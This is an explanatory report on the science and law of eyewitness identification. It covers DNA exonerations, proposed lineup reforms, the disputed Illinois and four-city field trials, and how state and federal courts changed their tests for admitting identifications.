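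Wells and colleagues added twelve more cases and found mistaken identifications in 36 of the 40. As the number of exonerations grew, the share fell to 239 of the Innocence Project's 351 cases (68%) by 2018, according to the Association for Psychological Science. *European exonerations* put it at about 69% in 2026.

The 69% figure is the share of known wrongful convictions that involved a mistaken witness, so it does not mean that 69% of identifications, or anything near it, are wrong. Calculating that error rate would also require a count of correct identifications. Suppose that mistaken witnesses helped to convict 70 of 100 exonerated prisoners, and that DNA had caught every such mistake. The share of exonerations involving a mistaken witness would be 70% whether witnesses had identified 700 defendants in comparable cases or 70,000, but the error rate would be one in ten in the first case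 and one in a thousand in the second.

The sample is also unusual. A prisoner can use DNA only if the culprit left some and the authorities kept it. The evidence in the case of Frederick Daye, a Californian who served ten years, was due to be destroyed when his lawyer intervened. Robbers seldom leave usable DNA, so the exonerations reveal very little about witnesses to robberies, who may have seen the culprit for only a few seconds.

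Better lineups wouldn't have prevented all 36 misidentifications in the sample. One of the men counted, Charles Dabbs, was a distant cousin of his accuser, and another, Gerald Davis, was a friend of his accuser's family. The accuser of a third, Gary Dotson, later said that she had invented the rape. Eyewitness error also overlapped with other causes. Eight of the first 28 cases involved allegations of official misconduct, and in several of those a police chemist, Fred Zain, had given false evidence about blood or semen.

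Nineteen laboratories also told Connors and colleagues that DNA had excluded the suspect in about 23% of the 21,621 cases they had received. Some people argued that a similar share of earlier convictions must have been wrong. Rockne Harmon, a California prosecutor who wrote one of the study's forewords, replied that too many things affect the exclusion rate for it to support this conclusion. He was right, because the suspects whom police send for testing are a different group from the defendants whom juries convict.

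The exonerations refuted the claim that real witnesses are too cautious to make such mistakes. Kirk Bloodsworth had gone to death row after five witnesses placed him with a murdered child. But researchers couldn't tell from the exonerations which procedures cause errors. Officers who knew which person was the suspect had run the lineups in these cases, but they had also run nearly all the lineups in which witnesses were right. Researchers still needed experiments that compared one procedure with another.

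### Four rules for lineups

In 1996 the American Psychology-Law Society, a professional body for researchers in the field, appointed a committee to turn the experiments into advice. The committee, which included Gary Wells and Roy Malpass, wanted to make identifications more reliable, not to make juries more sceptical. The society accepted its paper in March 1998. The paper makes four recommendations:

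1. The person who runs the lineup shouldn't know which member is the suspect, because someone who knows may lead the witness to him without meaning to.
2. That person should tell the witness that the culprit may be absent, so that she doesn't simply choose the closest match. The witness should also hear that the person running the lineup doesn't know who the suspect is, so that she doesn't look for hints.
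3. The suspect shouldn't stand out, either from the witness's description or for any other reason, because a witness who is looking for the closest match will then tend to choose him.
4. The witness should say how confident she is before anyone comments on her choice, because later comments can change her confidence.

The evidence for the first recommendation was the weakest. Wells and colleagues knew of no study showing that officers influence witnesses in actual cases, so they relied on research about experimenters and on a few striking incidents. In one robbery case, a detective put a photograph third in an array, thinking it showed his suspect, James Washington. It showed somebody else, who wasn't a suspect, but the witness picked it. Wells later showed Washington's real photograph to fifty people and asked which man in the array looked most like him, and none chose number three. Wells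 and colleagues treated this as proof that the detective had influenced the witness, but a witness who was guessing would have picked number three one time in six.

Researchers can test a lineup against the third recommendation by giving the witness's description of the culprit to people who never saw the crime and asking them to find the suspect. If they pick him more often than chance would predict, a real witness could also pick him without remembering the culprit's face. Choosing fillers who fit the description still requires judgment. A witness who saw a clean-shaven man may not mention that he had no beard, so a lineup of bearded fillers could fit her description and still be unfair to a clean-shaven suspect.

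For the fourth recommendation, the committee could cite an experiment that Elizabeth Luus and Wells had published in 1994. They staged a theft in front of pairs of people, 136 of whom then identified the wrong person. Witnesses who heard nothing about their partner's choice rated their confidence at 6.9 out of 10 on average. The average was 8.8 among those who heard that their partner had chosen the same person, and 3.6 among those who heard that their partner thought the thief was absent.

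The committee says that weighing the other evidence is the jury's job, though an officer might argue that learning about it should make a witness more confident, since it makes her choice more likely to be right. Suppose an officer tells a hesitant witness that the man she picked has a record of similar crimes, and the judge later rules that the jury may not hear about the record. The record can still affect the verdict, because the witness will sound surer than her memory justifies.

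The committee also considered recommending sequential lineups but didn't make them a rule. Like most researchers then, it believed that sequential lineups reduced errors, but it feared that they might do more harm than good if the officer knew who the suspect was. Sequential lineups also required a bigger change in police practice and were harder to explain. The committee encouraged police to record lineups on video but didn't make this a rule either, partly because of the cost and partly because police might use the recording as an excuse to avoid double-blind administration.

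The four rules would still leave a considerable risk of misidentification. The paper cites an estimate that about 60% of real witnesses choose somebody when the culprit is absent. In a fair six-person lineup, one-sixth of those choices would fall on the innocent suspect, so witnesses would identify an innocent suspect in 10% of lineups without the culprit.

### The working group's compromise

Janet Reno, the US Attorney General, read the 1996 study and told the National Institute of Justice, her department's research agency, to address the problems it revealed. The institute assembled a group of 34 people: 17 from law enforcement, six prosecutors, four defence lawyers and seven researchers. Its members included three of the 1998 paper's authors and Rod Lindsay, who had devised the sequential lineup with Wells. The group met three times between October 1998 and May 1999, and 95 organisations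 and individuals received a draft for comment.

The National Institute of Justice's guide, *Eyewitness Evidence* (1999), covers the whole investigation, starting with the emergency call. It tells police to separate witnesses and to ask "What can you tell me about the car?" before "What color was the car?", and never to ask "Was the car red?" Its lineup procedures include much of what the psychologists had recommended.

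| Measure | 1998 paper | 1999 guide |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Double-blind administration | Recommended | Left for future testing |
| Warning that the culprit may be absent | Recommended | Included |
| Fillers who fit the description | Recommended | Included, with at least five in a photo array |
| Confidence statement before feedback | Recommended | Included, in the witness's own words |
| Sequential lineup | Supported, but not made a rule | Procedure described, but not preferred |
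| Video | Encouraged, but not made a rule | Photograph or video of a live lineup |

The Suffolk District Attorney's *Report of the Task Force on Eyewitness Evidence*, which later recommended both double-blind and sequential lineups for Boston, says that some members of the national guide's working group had pressed for them but the group couldn't agree. The guide gives the objections without attributing them. One was that some jurisdictions might find double-blind lineups impractical, which could well be true of a department with few officers. According to the guide, research favoured sequential lineups, but there was no consensus on how to run them. Because the group worked by consensus, its seven researchers couldn't get a measure adopted if a determined minority opposed it.

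The objection to double-blind lineups was a reason not to require them everywhere, but the guide could still have recommended them for departments that had the staff, since officers need only "consider" some other steps in the guide. Given the later evidence, the decision on sequential lineups looks wiser now than it did to many psychologists at the time.

The guide would have changed only part of what happened to Cotton. An officer who followed it would have written down "I think this is the guy" and "looks the most like him", and the defence could have read those words to the jury. But the guide has no rule against showing a witness the same suspect twice, and it recommends withholding information about the person she picked only until she has said how certain she is.

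### Advice that nobody had to follow

The guide says that it is "not a legal mandate". The National Institute of Justice's notice at the front of the printed version adds that nobody may rely on it to create legally enforceable rights. The federal government doesn't run local police departments, so the institute could publish good practice but couldn't order them to adopt it.

Defendants could therefore do little if police breached the guide. A defence lawyer could ask a detective in front of the jury why he had ignored the Justice Department's advice. But a judge at a suppression hearing still applied the Manson test, and the guide says that evidence from other procedures isn't necessarily invalid. Since most cases end in plea bargains, most detectives would never face the question. The institute had not studied how much its procedures would improve identifications, and it planned training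 materials and field tests. Departments were free to ignore the guide, and *Nationwide Survey of Policies and Practices in Eyewitness Identification* (Amendola, Valdovinos Olson and colleagues, 2025) still described a lag between science and practice a quarter of a century later.

New Jersey's Attorney General, John Farmer, could require police to change their procedures, not just advise them to. In April 2001 he issued statewide guidelines that drew on the federal guide and added the two measures it had left out. Someone other than the main investigator was to run the lineup, and witnesses were to see the faces one at a time. Farmer allowed exceptions where this wasn't possible, which accommodated small departments while keeping the rule for large ones.

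In New Jersey, the governor appoints the county prosecutors, and a 1970 statute makes the attorney general the state's chief law enforcement officer, with power to supervise these prosecutors and take over their cases. The prosecutors in turn oversee the local police, so instructions from the attorney general's office reach every department in the state. Attorneys general in most other states have no such control. Police chiefs there usually answer to their town or city, and voters elect the local prosecutor.

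However, Farmer had authority over the police, not the courts. He wrote that the guidelines did not imply that identifications made in other ways were inadmissible. An officer who ignored them might have to answer to his superiors, but the prosecutor could still put the identification before a jury if it passed the Manson test, which New Jersey's courts then followed.

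## Police resistance and disputed field trials, 2001–2013

The United States has more than 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and outside New Jersey, reformers at first had to rely on persuasion. Many police officers and prosecutors had objections, some of them reasonable. A 2006 study of real lineups in Illinois seemed to prove the objectors right, and researchers spent years explaining why it had not proved them right.

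### The objections and the replies

Police worried that sequential lineups would let guilty people go, and laboratory results partly supported this concern. *Implementing the Lessons from Wrongful Convictions* (Findley, 2016) cites a combined analysis of the experiments, which suggested that the sequential method might reduce correct identifications from about 50% to about 35%. Identifications of innocent suspects fell from 27% to 9%.

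Whether this is a good trade depends on how often the culprit is in the lineup. If he is in 50 of every 100 lineups, the sequential method loses seven or eight identifications of guilty people and prevents nine identifications of innocent people. If he is in 90, it loses 13 or 14 and prevents about two. A detective who believes he nearly always has the right man will therefore see mostly a loss, and his belief is hard to refute because nobody knows how often the culprit is actually in the lineup.

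Supporters replied that many of the lost identifications were lucky guesses. They also had a newer analysis in which correct identifications fell by only eight percentage points. Wells, Steblay and Dysart (2011), in *A Test of the Simultaneous vs. Sequential Lineup Methods*, write that a mistaken identification also lets the culprit escape. By July 2011, investigators had found the real perpetrator in 36% of the DNA exonerations that involved a mistaken witness. Courts had convicted 31 of these perpetrators of 77 violent crimes, including 17 murders, committed after the wrongful convictions.

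The reply about guessing defends some reforms better than others. If a witness picks a guilty man because a detective hinted at him, her choice adds nothing to what the police already believed. But a witness who sees the culprit's face on its own may recognise him and still not feel quite sure enough to say so, in which case the police lose real evidence.

Finding people to administer double-blind lineups was another difficulty. During the Illinois study, a news report on Police1 said that police were already having some trouble finding blind administrators. Experience was similar in New Jersey, where 84% of agencies in a 2003 survey estimated that they used sequential lineups in every case, but only 62% estimated that they always used blind administrators.

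An officer who knew who the suspect was had two inexpensive options, which were to use the folder shuffle or to let the witness view the photographs on a computer screen that the officer couldn't see. Findley cites the Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Model Policy and Procedure for Eyewitness Identification* for both methods. A small department that chose the folder shuffle also had to accept the disputed sequential format, but the screen could show all six faces together. Reformers could also point to Hennepin County, Minnesota, which ran 280 double-blind sequential lineups in a pilot described in *Blind/Sequential Police Lineup Procedures*. The California Commission on the Fair Administration of Justice (2006) heard from a prosecutor that police in Santa Clara County had used such lineups for nearly four years without complaint.

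Prosecutors also had reason to be wary of written rules. Once a department has a policy, a defence lawyer can ask a detective in front of the jury why he skipped a step, even if it made no difference. Wells, Steblay and Dysart designed their later trial with similar challenges in mind. They never showed the suspect's photograph first, in case the defence questioned an identification of the first face in a sequence. They also showed every photograph even after the witness had chosen, so that nobody could argue she had seen only two. Findley notes that police and prosecutors also often resist rules requiring a prompt confidence statement, although researchers don't dispute the value of these rules.

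Having no policy gives a detective only limited protection, because the defence can still question him about the Justice Department's 1999 guide. A better policy lets officers depart from a rule when they must and has them record why. The software in the later trial included a question about whether any part of the procedure had been impossible to follow, with a box for the officer's explanation. Even so, a 2013 survey by the Police Executive Research Forum, a policing organisation, found that 64% of agencies had no written policy on photo arrays.

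One old objection remained, that students watching a staged crime are not like frightened victims of a real one. Wells and colleagues report the standard replies: stress and fear reduce accuracy, students do better than other groups, and it makes no difference whether people believe the crime is real. Laboratory studies might therefore overstate how accurate real witnesses are.

The claim about belief is too strong, because belief had mattered in Kohnken and Maass's experiment. The other replies concern how often witnesses are wrong, but a police chief choosing between two lineups needs to know which works better with real victims, and finding that out required a trial in real cases.

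### The Illinois pilot

Illinois was the first state to commission a large field trial. A commission on the death penalty had recommended double-blind and sequential lineups in 2002, and the legislature ordered a year-long study before deciding whether to require them. Sheri Mecklenburg, who became general counsel to the Chicago police, directed the study. Officers in Chicago, Evanston and Joliet compared their traditional lineups, which were simultaneous and run by the case detective, with double-blind sequential ones.

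The results appeared in March 2006. *Traditional police lineups valuable* (2006) gives the number of lineups and how often witnesses picked the suspect from the traditional ones. An article on Police1 gives the filler and overall identification rates, and the other figures follow from these rates.

| | Traditional: simultaneous, detective knew the suspect | New: sequential, double-blind |
| --- | --- | --- |
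| Number of lineups | 319 | 229 |
| Witness picked the suspect | 60% | about 44% |
| Witness picked a filler | 3% | 9% |
| Witness picked nobody | about 38% | about 47% |

The pilot's report concluded that the traditional method was more reliable. Taken at face value, its figures meant that a police department switching to the new lineups would get over a quarter fewer identifications of suspects and three times as many witnesses picking someone known to be innocent. These results contradicted the laboratory research. Wells and colleagues note that the traditional lineups did better on both measures in only two of the three cities.

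### Why the result was uninterpretable

All the sequential lineups were blind, meaning that the administrator didn't know who the suspect was, and none of the simultaneous ones were. Because of this confound, nobody could tell whether the format or the administrator had caused the difference in results. The confound arose partly because the legislature had asked the study's designers to compare the whole proposed package with existing practice. That was a reasonable question for a legislature to ask, but counting witnesses' picks can't answer it if the detective may have influenced them.

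A detective who knows which person is the suspect can reduce the recorded number of filler picks without making any witness more accurate. Suppose 100 witnesses view a double-blind lineup, and 44 pick the suspect, 9 pick a filler and 47 pick nobody. If the detective runs the lineup instead, three of the nine who would have picked a filler might hear "Take your time, look at all of them" and switch to the suspect. Another three might name a filler so hesitantly that the detective records no identification. Thirteen who would have picked nobody might notice him pause over the suspect's photograph and choose it. The totals would then be 60 for the suspect, 3 for fillers and 37 for nobody, almost exactly the result of the traditional lineups in Illinois.

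The detective's hints don't improve anyone's memory in this example. They would work equally well if his suspect were innocent, and some of the 16 extra identifications would then be wrong.

Wells and colleagues report that, according to a later addendum to the Illinois study, detectives running the traditional lineups did not record an unknown number of filler picks because they thought the witness wasn't sure enough.

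There is less evidence that the detectives steered witnesses. Ross and Malpass (2008), in *Moving Forward*, found no convincing evidence that the lack of blinding explained the filler results. Malpass wasn't a neutral observer, as he had analysed the pilot's data, but the early experiment by Phillips and colleagues supported his point. In that experiment, informed administrators increased false identifications only in sequential lineups. Ross and Malpass still thought the pilot had worse problems than the confound.

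One such problem was that none of the three cities assigned cases to the groups at random. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers sued the Illinois police agencies for the data in February 2007 (Pond, 2007) and eventually obtained 100 files from Evanston. Steblay (2011), in *What We Know Now*, found from these files that the groups had differed from the start. Witnesses in the traditional lineups, for instance, were more likely to have already identified the suspect. The sequential lineups had more of the difficult cases, such as those with a long delay or a suspect of a different race from the witness. Given these differences, the traditional lineups would probably have produced better results in Evanston even if all the lineups had been administered blind.

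A research centre at John Jay College in New York asked seven prominent social scientists to review the Illinois study's design. They included the Nobel laureate Daniel Kahneman and Robert Rosenthal, whose work on experimenters' expectations had inspired the case for blind lineups. In *Policy Forum*, Schacter, Dawes and colleagues concluded that the confound had severe consequences for applying the results. The Innocence Project's *Social scientists say Illinois identification report is unreliable* quotes their conclusion that the design made most outcomes "difficult or impossible to interpret".

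Mecklenburg defended the study as a valuable test in real cases. She said at a Chicago symposium that reform advocates had resisted the study more than the police had resisted trying the new lineups.

### How a bad trial slowed reform

Opponents of reform could use the pilot to justify waiting even if its findings were wrong, as long as it raised enough doubt. *No way to put lipstick on this pig* (2007), a post on a blog that campaigned for reform, complained that the findings had reached the front page of the *New York Times* and become "serious impediments to reform in Legislatures around the country". Wells and colleagues also blamed the dispute over sequential lineups for holding back uncontroversial changes in many places. Both sources supported reform, and it is hard to know how many legislatures would have acted sooner without the pilot. Some officials weren't persuaded by it, including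 Wisconsin's justice department, which published a response in July 2006 that rejected the study as flawed, and kept its own model policy. But Malpass still cited the pilot's result years later, when he told Starr (2012), in *False Eyewitness*, that Wells "claims far more for sequential lineups than can be supported by the science".

Reformers would probably have been better off with no trial. Before 2006, a sceptical police chief could say only that nobody had properly tested the new lineups in real cases, and reformers could agree and offer to test them. Afterwards, he could cite results from more than 500 real lineups. Reformers then had to explain confounding to people who had read a simple headline, and they sounded as if they were making excuses for a result they disliked.

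The pilot also combined a well-supported reform, blind administration, with a doubtful one, the sequential lineup. A department might have adopted blind administration on principle, as most laboratories do, and decided on the lineup format later. But because the two performed badly together, a chief who distrusted sequential lineups had a reason to distrust blind ones too. The flaw was visible in the plan before the pilot began, but it took a lawsuit to get the data showing that the groups were uneven, and results from a better trial didn't appear until 2011.

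### A better trial, in four cities

In September 2006, scientists, police and lawyers met in Greensboro, North Carolina, to agree on how to run a proper field experiment. They wanted blind administration in both groups, random assignment, and laptops to record every answer. The American Judicature Society, which worked to improve the courts, oversaw the resulting trial with partners including the Innocence Project and the Police Foundation.

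The case detective chose the suspect's photograph and five fillers as usual and loaded them onto the department's server. A second officer, who wasn't supposed to know the suspect, opened the lineup on a laptop and handed it to the witness. After the witness pressed "Start", the software decided at random whether to show the faces together or one at a time, and in what order. It gave the instructions on screen and in a recorded voice, including a warning that the culprit might not be in the lineup. Witnesses could answer "yes", "no" or "not sure", and the laptop recorded the session. Those who saw the faces one at a time could go through them again if they asked.

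Police in Austin, Tucson, San Diego and Charlotte ran 855 lineups, 615 of them in Austin. Charlotte had to drop out early because a new North Carolina law required sequential lineups. Wells and colleagues excluded 358 lineups for reasons such as the witness already knowing the suspect or having seen his picture since the crime. The most common reason, which applied to 59% of the excluded lineups, was that the lineup hadn't been double-blind. Those lineups made up about a quarter of the total, even though the departments had agreed to join a study of blind procedures, so the objection about staffing had a real basis.

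| Result in the 497 remaining lineups | Simultaneous | Sequential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Witness picked the suspect | 25.5% | 27.3% |
| Witness picked a filler | 18.1% | 12.2% |
| Witness picked nobody | 56.4% | 60.5% |
| Share of those picking nobody who were "not sure" | 19.2% | 46.5% |

Wells and colleagues concluded that the sequential lineup led to fewer mistakes without reducing identifications of suspects. They also warned that it did not eliminate mistakes, since 31% of the witnesses who picked someone from a sequential lineup picked a filler. The journal version of the study, *Double-Blind Photo Lineups Using Actual Eyewitnesses*, describes the differences between the formats as relatively small.

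### What a trial can measure when guilt is unknown

In a field trial, nobody knows which suspects are guilty. The rate at which witnesses pick suspects, S, therefore combines two rates that nobody can observe separately:

S = p × C + (1 − p) × F

Here p is the share of suspects who are guilty, C is the rate at which witnesses pick the guilty ones, and F is the rate at which they pick the innocent ones. Suppose half of the suspects are guilty and S is 26%. Witnesses might be picking 48% of the guilty suspects and 4% of the innocent ones, which would be good, or 32% and 20%, which would be alarming. Random assignment makes p about the same for both formats, but p is still unknown. The similar suspect rates in the four cities therefore aren't enough to show that the two formats were equally accurate.

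A filler pick is the only response that is certainly an error. It can also hinder an investigation. In one case from the field trial, a detective put the wrong man in a lineup because he shared the suspect's name, and the witness picked a filler. When the police found the right suspect, they couldn't show her a new lineup without raising serious doubts about her reliability.

Researchers can use filler picks to estimate how often witnesses pick innocent suspects, but only if the lineups are fair. The one-sixth rule assumes that an innocent suspect gets one pick for every five that go to fillers. By this rule, witnesses picked an innocent suspect in at most 3.6% of the simultaneous lineups and 2.4% of the sequential ones. The true figures would be lower, since some of the filler picks came from lineups that included the culprit. The rule fails if the suspect stands out, because witnesses then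 make fewer filler picks, which are recorded as errors, and are more likely to pick an innocent suspect. The detectives in the trial had chosen the fillers by their usual criteria.

### Disputes over the four-city results

The statistical evidence for the sequential lineup was also fragile. Wells and colleagues described the difference in filler picks as significant, with less than a 5% probability of arising by chance. Their percentages correspond to about 47 filler picks in 259 simultaneous lineups and 29 in 238 sequential ones. A standard two-sided test gives a probability of about 6.5%. The result passes the 5% threshold only in a one-sided test for a reduction, which is defensible because the laboratory studies had predicted one.

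The trial was also too small to rule out the drop in correct identifications that worried the police. The difference in suspect picks had a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. If half of the lineups contained the culprit, the eight-point drop in correct identifications found in laboratories would reduce suspect picks by only about four points, well within that margin. The result also depended partly on second viewings. On the first pass through the photographs, witnesses picked the suspect in 23.5% of sequential lineups, slightly fewer than in simultaneous ones.

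Karen Amendola of the Police Foundation and the psychologist John Wixted tried to better assess whether the suspects witnesses identified were guilty. Using cases from Austin, they compared the other evidence against these suspects and found that it was stronger against those picked from simultaneous lineups. If other evidence is a fair guide to guilt, simultaneous lineups worked better. Wells, Dysart and Steblay (2015) replied that the conclusion rested on a small subset of the data, 52 of 236 cases, which they argued happened to favour the simultaneous lineup. Amendola and Wixted said they had used only Austin's cases to avoid mixing differences between cities with differences between lineup formats.

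Checking identifications against other evidence is also difficult because that evidence may not be independent of the identification. Detectives who have a positive identification may look harder for evidence against that suspect, and a defendant may plead guilty because a witness has picked him. Even so, the approach was a reasonable attempt to learn something that filler picks couldn't reveal. The National Research Council left the choice of lineup format open in 2014.

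The trial didn't compare blind with informed administration, although researchers considered blinding the more important reform and the organisers had thought about testing it. If informed detectives had obtained more identifications of suspects, critics would have said they steered the witnesses, embarrassing the departments and causing trouble for prosecutors in those cases. If there had been no difference, sceptics could have said the detectives were more careful than usual because researchers were watching. About 200 of the trial's lineups weren't blind, but the computer hadn't chosen them at random. An officer might have run one because no colleague was free, so comparing them with the blind lineups would risk repeating the Illinois mistake of comparing different kinds of case.

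## State courts change the admissibility test, 2011–2026

New Jersey's attorney general had issued lineup rules in 2001, but said that a breach shouldn't make an identification inadmissible. A killing in Camden two years later led the state's courts to reconsider that position, and then the Manson test itself.

### The investigators who came into the room

Early on 1 January 2003, two men forced their way into an apartment to collect $160 from Rodney Harper. James Womble, who was there, knew one of the men, George Clark. The other, a stranger, held Womble at gunpoint in a small, dark hallway while Clark shot Harper in another room. Womble had drunk champagne and wine and smoked crack cocaine that night, and he said he didn't get "a real good look" at the stranger.

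Thirteen days later Womble viewed a photo array. Thomas Weber, a detective from outside the investigation, warned him that the culprit might be absent and showed him eight photographs one at a time. Womble narrowed them to two and couldn't choose. Weber told the two investigators on the case, who then spoke to Womble. They promised him protection, and one of them said, "just do what you have to do, and we'll be out of here." Weber showed the array again, and Womble slammed his hand on the table when he saw Larry Henderson's photograph.

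The investigators testified that they didn't know whether Henderson was one of the last two, so they may not have pointed Womble towards him. But they had implied that there was somebody to identify, which undermined Weber's warning. Their explanation that Womble was holding back out of fear is also plausible, because Clark had threatened Womble, who had already lied to the police once. Henderson admitted that he had gone to the apartment with Clark and waited in the hallway, but denied taking part in the shooting. Womble may well have picked the right man after a bad procedure, and excluding the evidence is hardest to justify in such a case.

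The trial judge found nothing improper in what the investigators did, so under the Manson test he didn't have to weigh the effect of the drugs, the dark hallway or the gun. A jury acquitted Henderson of murder but convicted him of reckless manslaughter and other offences, and he received an eleven-year sentence.

In 2008 the state's intermediate appeal court ordered a new hearing. It held that the investigators had materially breached the 2001 guidelines, and that a judge must therefore presume the procedure was suggestive. Prosecutors objected that this penalised the attorney general for adopting good rules. The objection has some merit, because officials have a reason to recommend less if they expect courts to turn every recommendation into a ground for challenge.

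### The special master's hearing

When the case reached New Jersey's Supreme Court, the judges decided they didn't have enough evidence to say whether the Manson test still made sense. In 2009 they appointed a retired judge, Geoffrey Gaulkin, as special master to hear the evidence and report back. Over ten days he heard seven experts, whose testimony filled more than 2,000 pages of transcript, and he received more than 200 published studies. Gary Wells testified for the Innocence Project, Steven Penrod for the defence and Roy Malpass for the state. The other four were three law professors and a former homicide investigator.

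Few courts had looked at the research so thoroughly. Connecticut's Supreme Court had considered six articles and reports in *State v. Marquez* (2009), including one on the flawed Illinois pilot, and concluded that the research was "in great flux". New Jersey's court declined to consider the Illinois study.

The state also raised Wigmore's old objection that research can't show whether a particular witness is right, but the court was choosing a procedure for all cases.

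Chief Justice Stuart Rabner (2011), in *State v. Larry R. Henderson*, wrote for a unanimous court that the Manson test had failed in three ways:

- It doesn't measure reliability well. Judges consider matters such as lighting only after finding that the police were suggestive, and suggestion can inflate three of the five factors.
- It doesn't deter the police, and may even reward suggestion, since the inflated factors help to get the identification admitted.
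- It assumes that jurors can recognise an honest witness who is wrong, and they often can't.

### The new procedure and its burdens

New Jersey "retooled" the Manson test, as Trenary (2013) puts it. A hearing now has four steps:

1. The defendant must show some evidence of suggestion, such as an officer's comment or a lineup that wasn't double-blind. Poor lighting or stress isn't enough to obtain a hearing.
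2. The prosecution must offer proof that the identification is reliable, taking account of both system and estimator variables. The judge can end the hearing if the claim of suggestion turns out to be baseless.
3. The defendant must prove "a very substantial likelihood of irreparable misidentification", a phrase from the federal cases.
4. If the defendant succeeds, the judge suppresses the identification. Otherwise the jury hears it, with instructions suited to the case.

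As a partial remedy, the judge can also bar testimony about the witness's confidence if nobody properly recorded it before someone confirmed the choice.

Defence lawyers at first asked for automatic suppression whenever police broke the guidelines. The court accepted that this might deter police more, but refused because it could exclude a lot of reliable evidence. It also declined to require a hearing in every identification case. Rabner thought judges would almost never exclude a witness for bad lighting alone, and asked how dark would be "too dark as a matter of law". The court expected the hearings themselves to deter police, since officers who wanted to avoid one would need to run identifications without suggestion.

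The third step, which assigns the final burden of proof, matters most when the judge is unsure. In *Henderson* the court put that burden on the defendant, so an identification of uncertain reliability goes to the jury. It had put the burden on the prosecution in *Michaels*, its earlier ruling on child witnesses.

At a new hearing, a different judge again admitted Womble's identification of Henderson. The judge found that Womble had stood within two feet of the gunman for about five minutes, near a lamp. He also said there was no evidence of how the crack and alcohol would have affected Womble's observation, and noted that Womble had been playing chess that night. The lack of evidence counted against Henderson, even though nobody could have measured Womble's intoxication afterwards.

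Henderson appealed and asked the court to make the state prove reliability by clear and convincing evidence, as in *Michaels*. In *State of New Jersey v. Larry R. Henderson*, Judge Fisher (2013) refused, holding that the state need only produce some relevant evidence, a burden that New Jersey's courts describe as "little more than a formality". In a part of the opinion that the other two judges didn't join, he questioned whether the new test protected defendants better than the federal one. The court affirmed the conviction. Henderson didn't get a trial with the new jury instructions, because the Supreme Court had allowed him a new trial only if the identification should have been excluded.

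### Suggestion that police didn't arrange

Five months after *Henderson*, Barion Perry's case narrowed the federal test. It began at about three in the morning in Nashua, New Hampshire, where Nubia Blandon had watched a man take things from a neighbour's car. A police officer came to her apartment and asked for a more specific description. Blandon pointed to her kitchen window and said that the man was in the car park, standing next to a policeman. The man was Perry, the only Black man in the vicinity. A month later she couldn't pick him from a photo array, but the jury heard about her first identification and convicted him of theft.

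In *Perry v. New Hampshire* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court held 8–1 that the Constitution requires a judge to screen an identification for reliability only if the police arranged unnecessarily suggestive circumstances. The Court rejected Perry's argument that it shouldn't matter who created the suggestive circumstances, because the *Manson* test depends mainly on reliability.

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, writing for the majority, gave three main reasons for rejecting the rule Perry proposed. Excluding identifications is partly meant to deter police misconduct, and there was none in this case. The rule would also be hard to limit. A witness might have poor eyesight, hold a grudge or have seen the defendant's picture in a newspaper, so judges would end up screening most identifications. Finally, juries normally decide whether evidence is reliable, and defendants have other protections, such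 as cross-examination, jury instructions and the ordinary rules of evidence. Perry's lawyer had used several of them.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, arguing that suggestion is dangerous because it can make an identification unreliable. An accidental showup, she said, can mislead a witness as much as a planned one, and the witness will be just as sure and just as hard to cross-examine. She also thought the majority's new line was unclear. If the officer had asked Blandon to go to the window, the result might have been different, though Blandon would have seen the same man beside the same policeman. She answered the fear of too many hearings by pointing to four federal appeals courts that had already been reviewing suggestive identifications, whether or not police arranged them, without a flood of claims.

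The majority was right that excluding Blandon's identification would have done little to change police conduct. But its rule gives a defendant no constitutional protection when, for example, a friend shows the witness the defendant's picture online, no matter how unreliable the resulting identification is. In *State v. Chen*, decided the same day as *Henderson*, New Jersey's Supreme Court held that a private person's suggestion can also justify a hearing. The victim of an attack in that case had looked at pictures of the suspect together with her husband.

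Sotomayor accepted that Perry might have lost anyway, since Blandon had identified him without hesitation soon after the crime. But she objected that no judge would now have to consider whether the identification was reliable.

### Oregon starts with the prosecution

Oregon's Supreme Court changed its test later in 2012, in a case with much worse police conduct. In August 2003, someone shot Sherl Hilde and her husband at a campsite, killing him. Earlier that day, the couple had found Samuel Lawson using their tent. On the way to the hospital, Hilde said at different times that the shooter was the man from the campsite, that he was the helicopter pilot, and that she hadn't seen his face.

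Two days later, sedated and with a breathing tube in her throat, the witness shook her head when shown a photo array that included Lawson. A detective then asked leading questions that described him, and she nodded. A month after the shooting, she again failed to pick him. In October she said she now believed the killer was the man from the campsite, but she declined to view another lineup, and detectives told her that the man she had identified was in custody. She later saw his picture in a newspaper. Shortly before the trial, a detective showed her a single photograph of Lawson and took her to a court hearing to look at him. She then picked him from one of the earlier arrays. At trial she said, "I'll never forget his face as long as I live."

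The trial judge admitted this testimony. Oregon's existing test used factors much like those in *Manson*, and an appeals court had decided that Hilde's identification was independent of everything the police had done.

Justice Paul De Muniz (2012), in *State of Oregon v. Samuel Adam Lawson*, based the new test on the state's evidence code. A defendant who makes a constitutional claim normally has to prove it, but under evidence law the side that offers evidence has to show that it is admissible. When the defence challenges an identification, Oregon prosecutors must therefore show two things:

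- The witness saw enough to be able to identify somebody.
- The identification more likely than not comes from what the witness saw, and not from another source such as a detective's suggestion.

The burden moves to the defendant only after that, and the defendant must show that the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs the value of the evidence. A judge can also admit the identification but exclude the witness's claim to be certain.

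One practical argument for starting with the prosecution is that the police know how they ran the procedure and the defence often doesn't. In Lawson's case, prosecutors had never told his lawyers about the single photograph or the visit to court.

The court also doubted that cross-examination would expose the problem. It cited an experiment in which mock jurors watched witnesses under cross-examination and believed 80% of the accurate ones and 79.5% of the inaccurate ones. This is weaker support for judicial screening than it may seem, because a judge may be no better than a juror at telling which witness is right, although a judge can examine the identification procedure.

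Lawson got a new trial. In a companion case, the court upheld the conviction of Stanley James, whom two shop workers had identified while he sat handcuffed in a police car. The workers had described an unusually large man and an unusually small one within minutes of a theft, and James and his companion fitted the description closely. The police had also found beer of the stolen brand in the companion's backpack.

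| | Federal test after *Perry* | New Jersey | Oregon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must show something first? | Defendant: police arranged unnecessary suggestion | Defendant: some evidence of suggestion | Prosecution: the identification comes from what the witness saw |
| Who has the final burden? | The Supreme Court hasn't said clearly | Defendant | Defendant |
| Can suggestion by private people count? | No | Yes | Yes, in the prosecution's first burden |
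| Can the judge exclude only the claim of certainty? | Not part of the test | Yes, in rare cases | Yes |

Oregon's test is less strict in practice than the first row may suggest. De Muniz expected judges to keep admitting most identifications. He also wrote that judges could exclude one as unfairly prejudicial only if the police had used suggestive procedures, which brings back part of the old threshold at the second stage.

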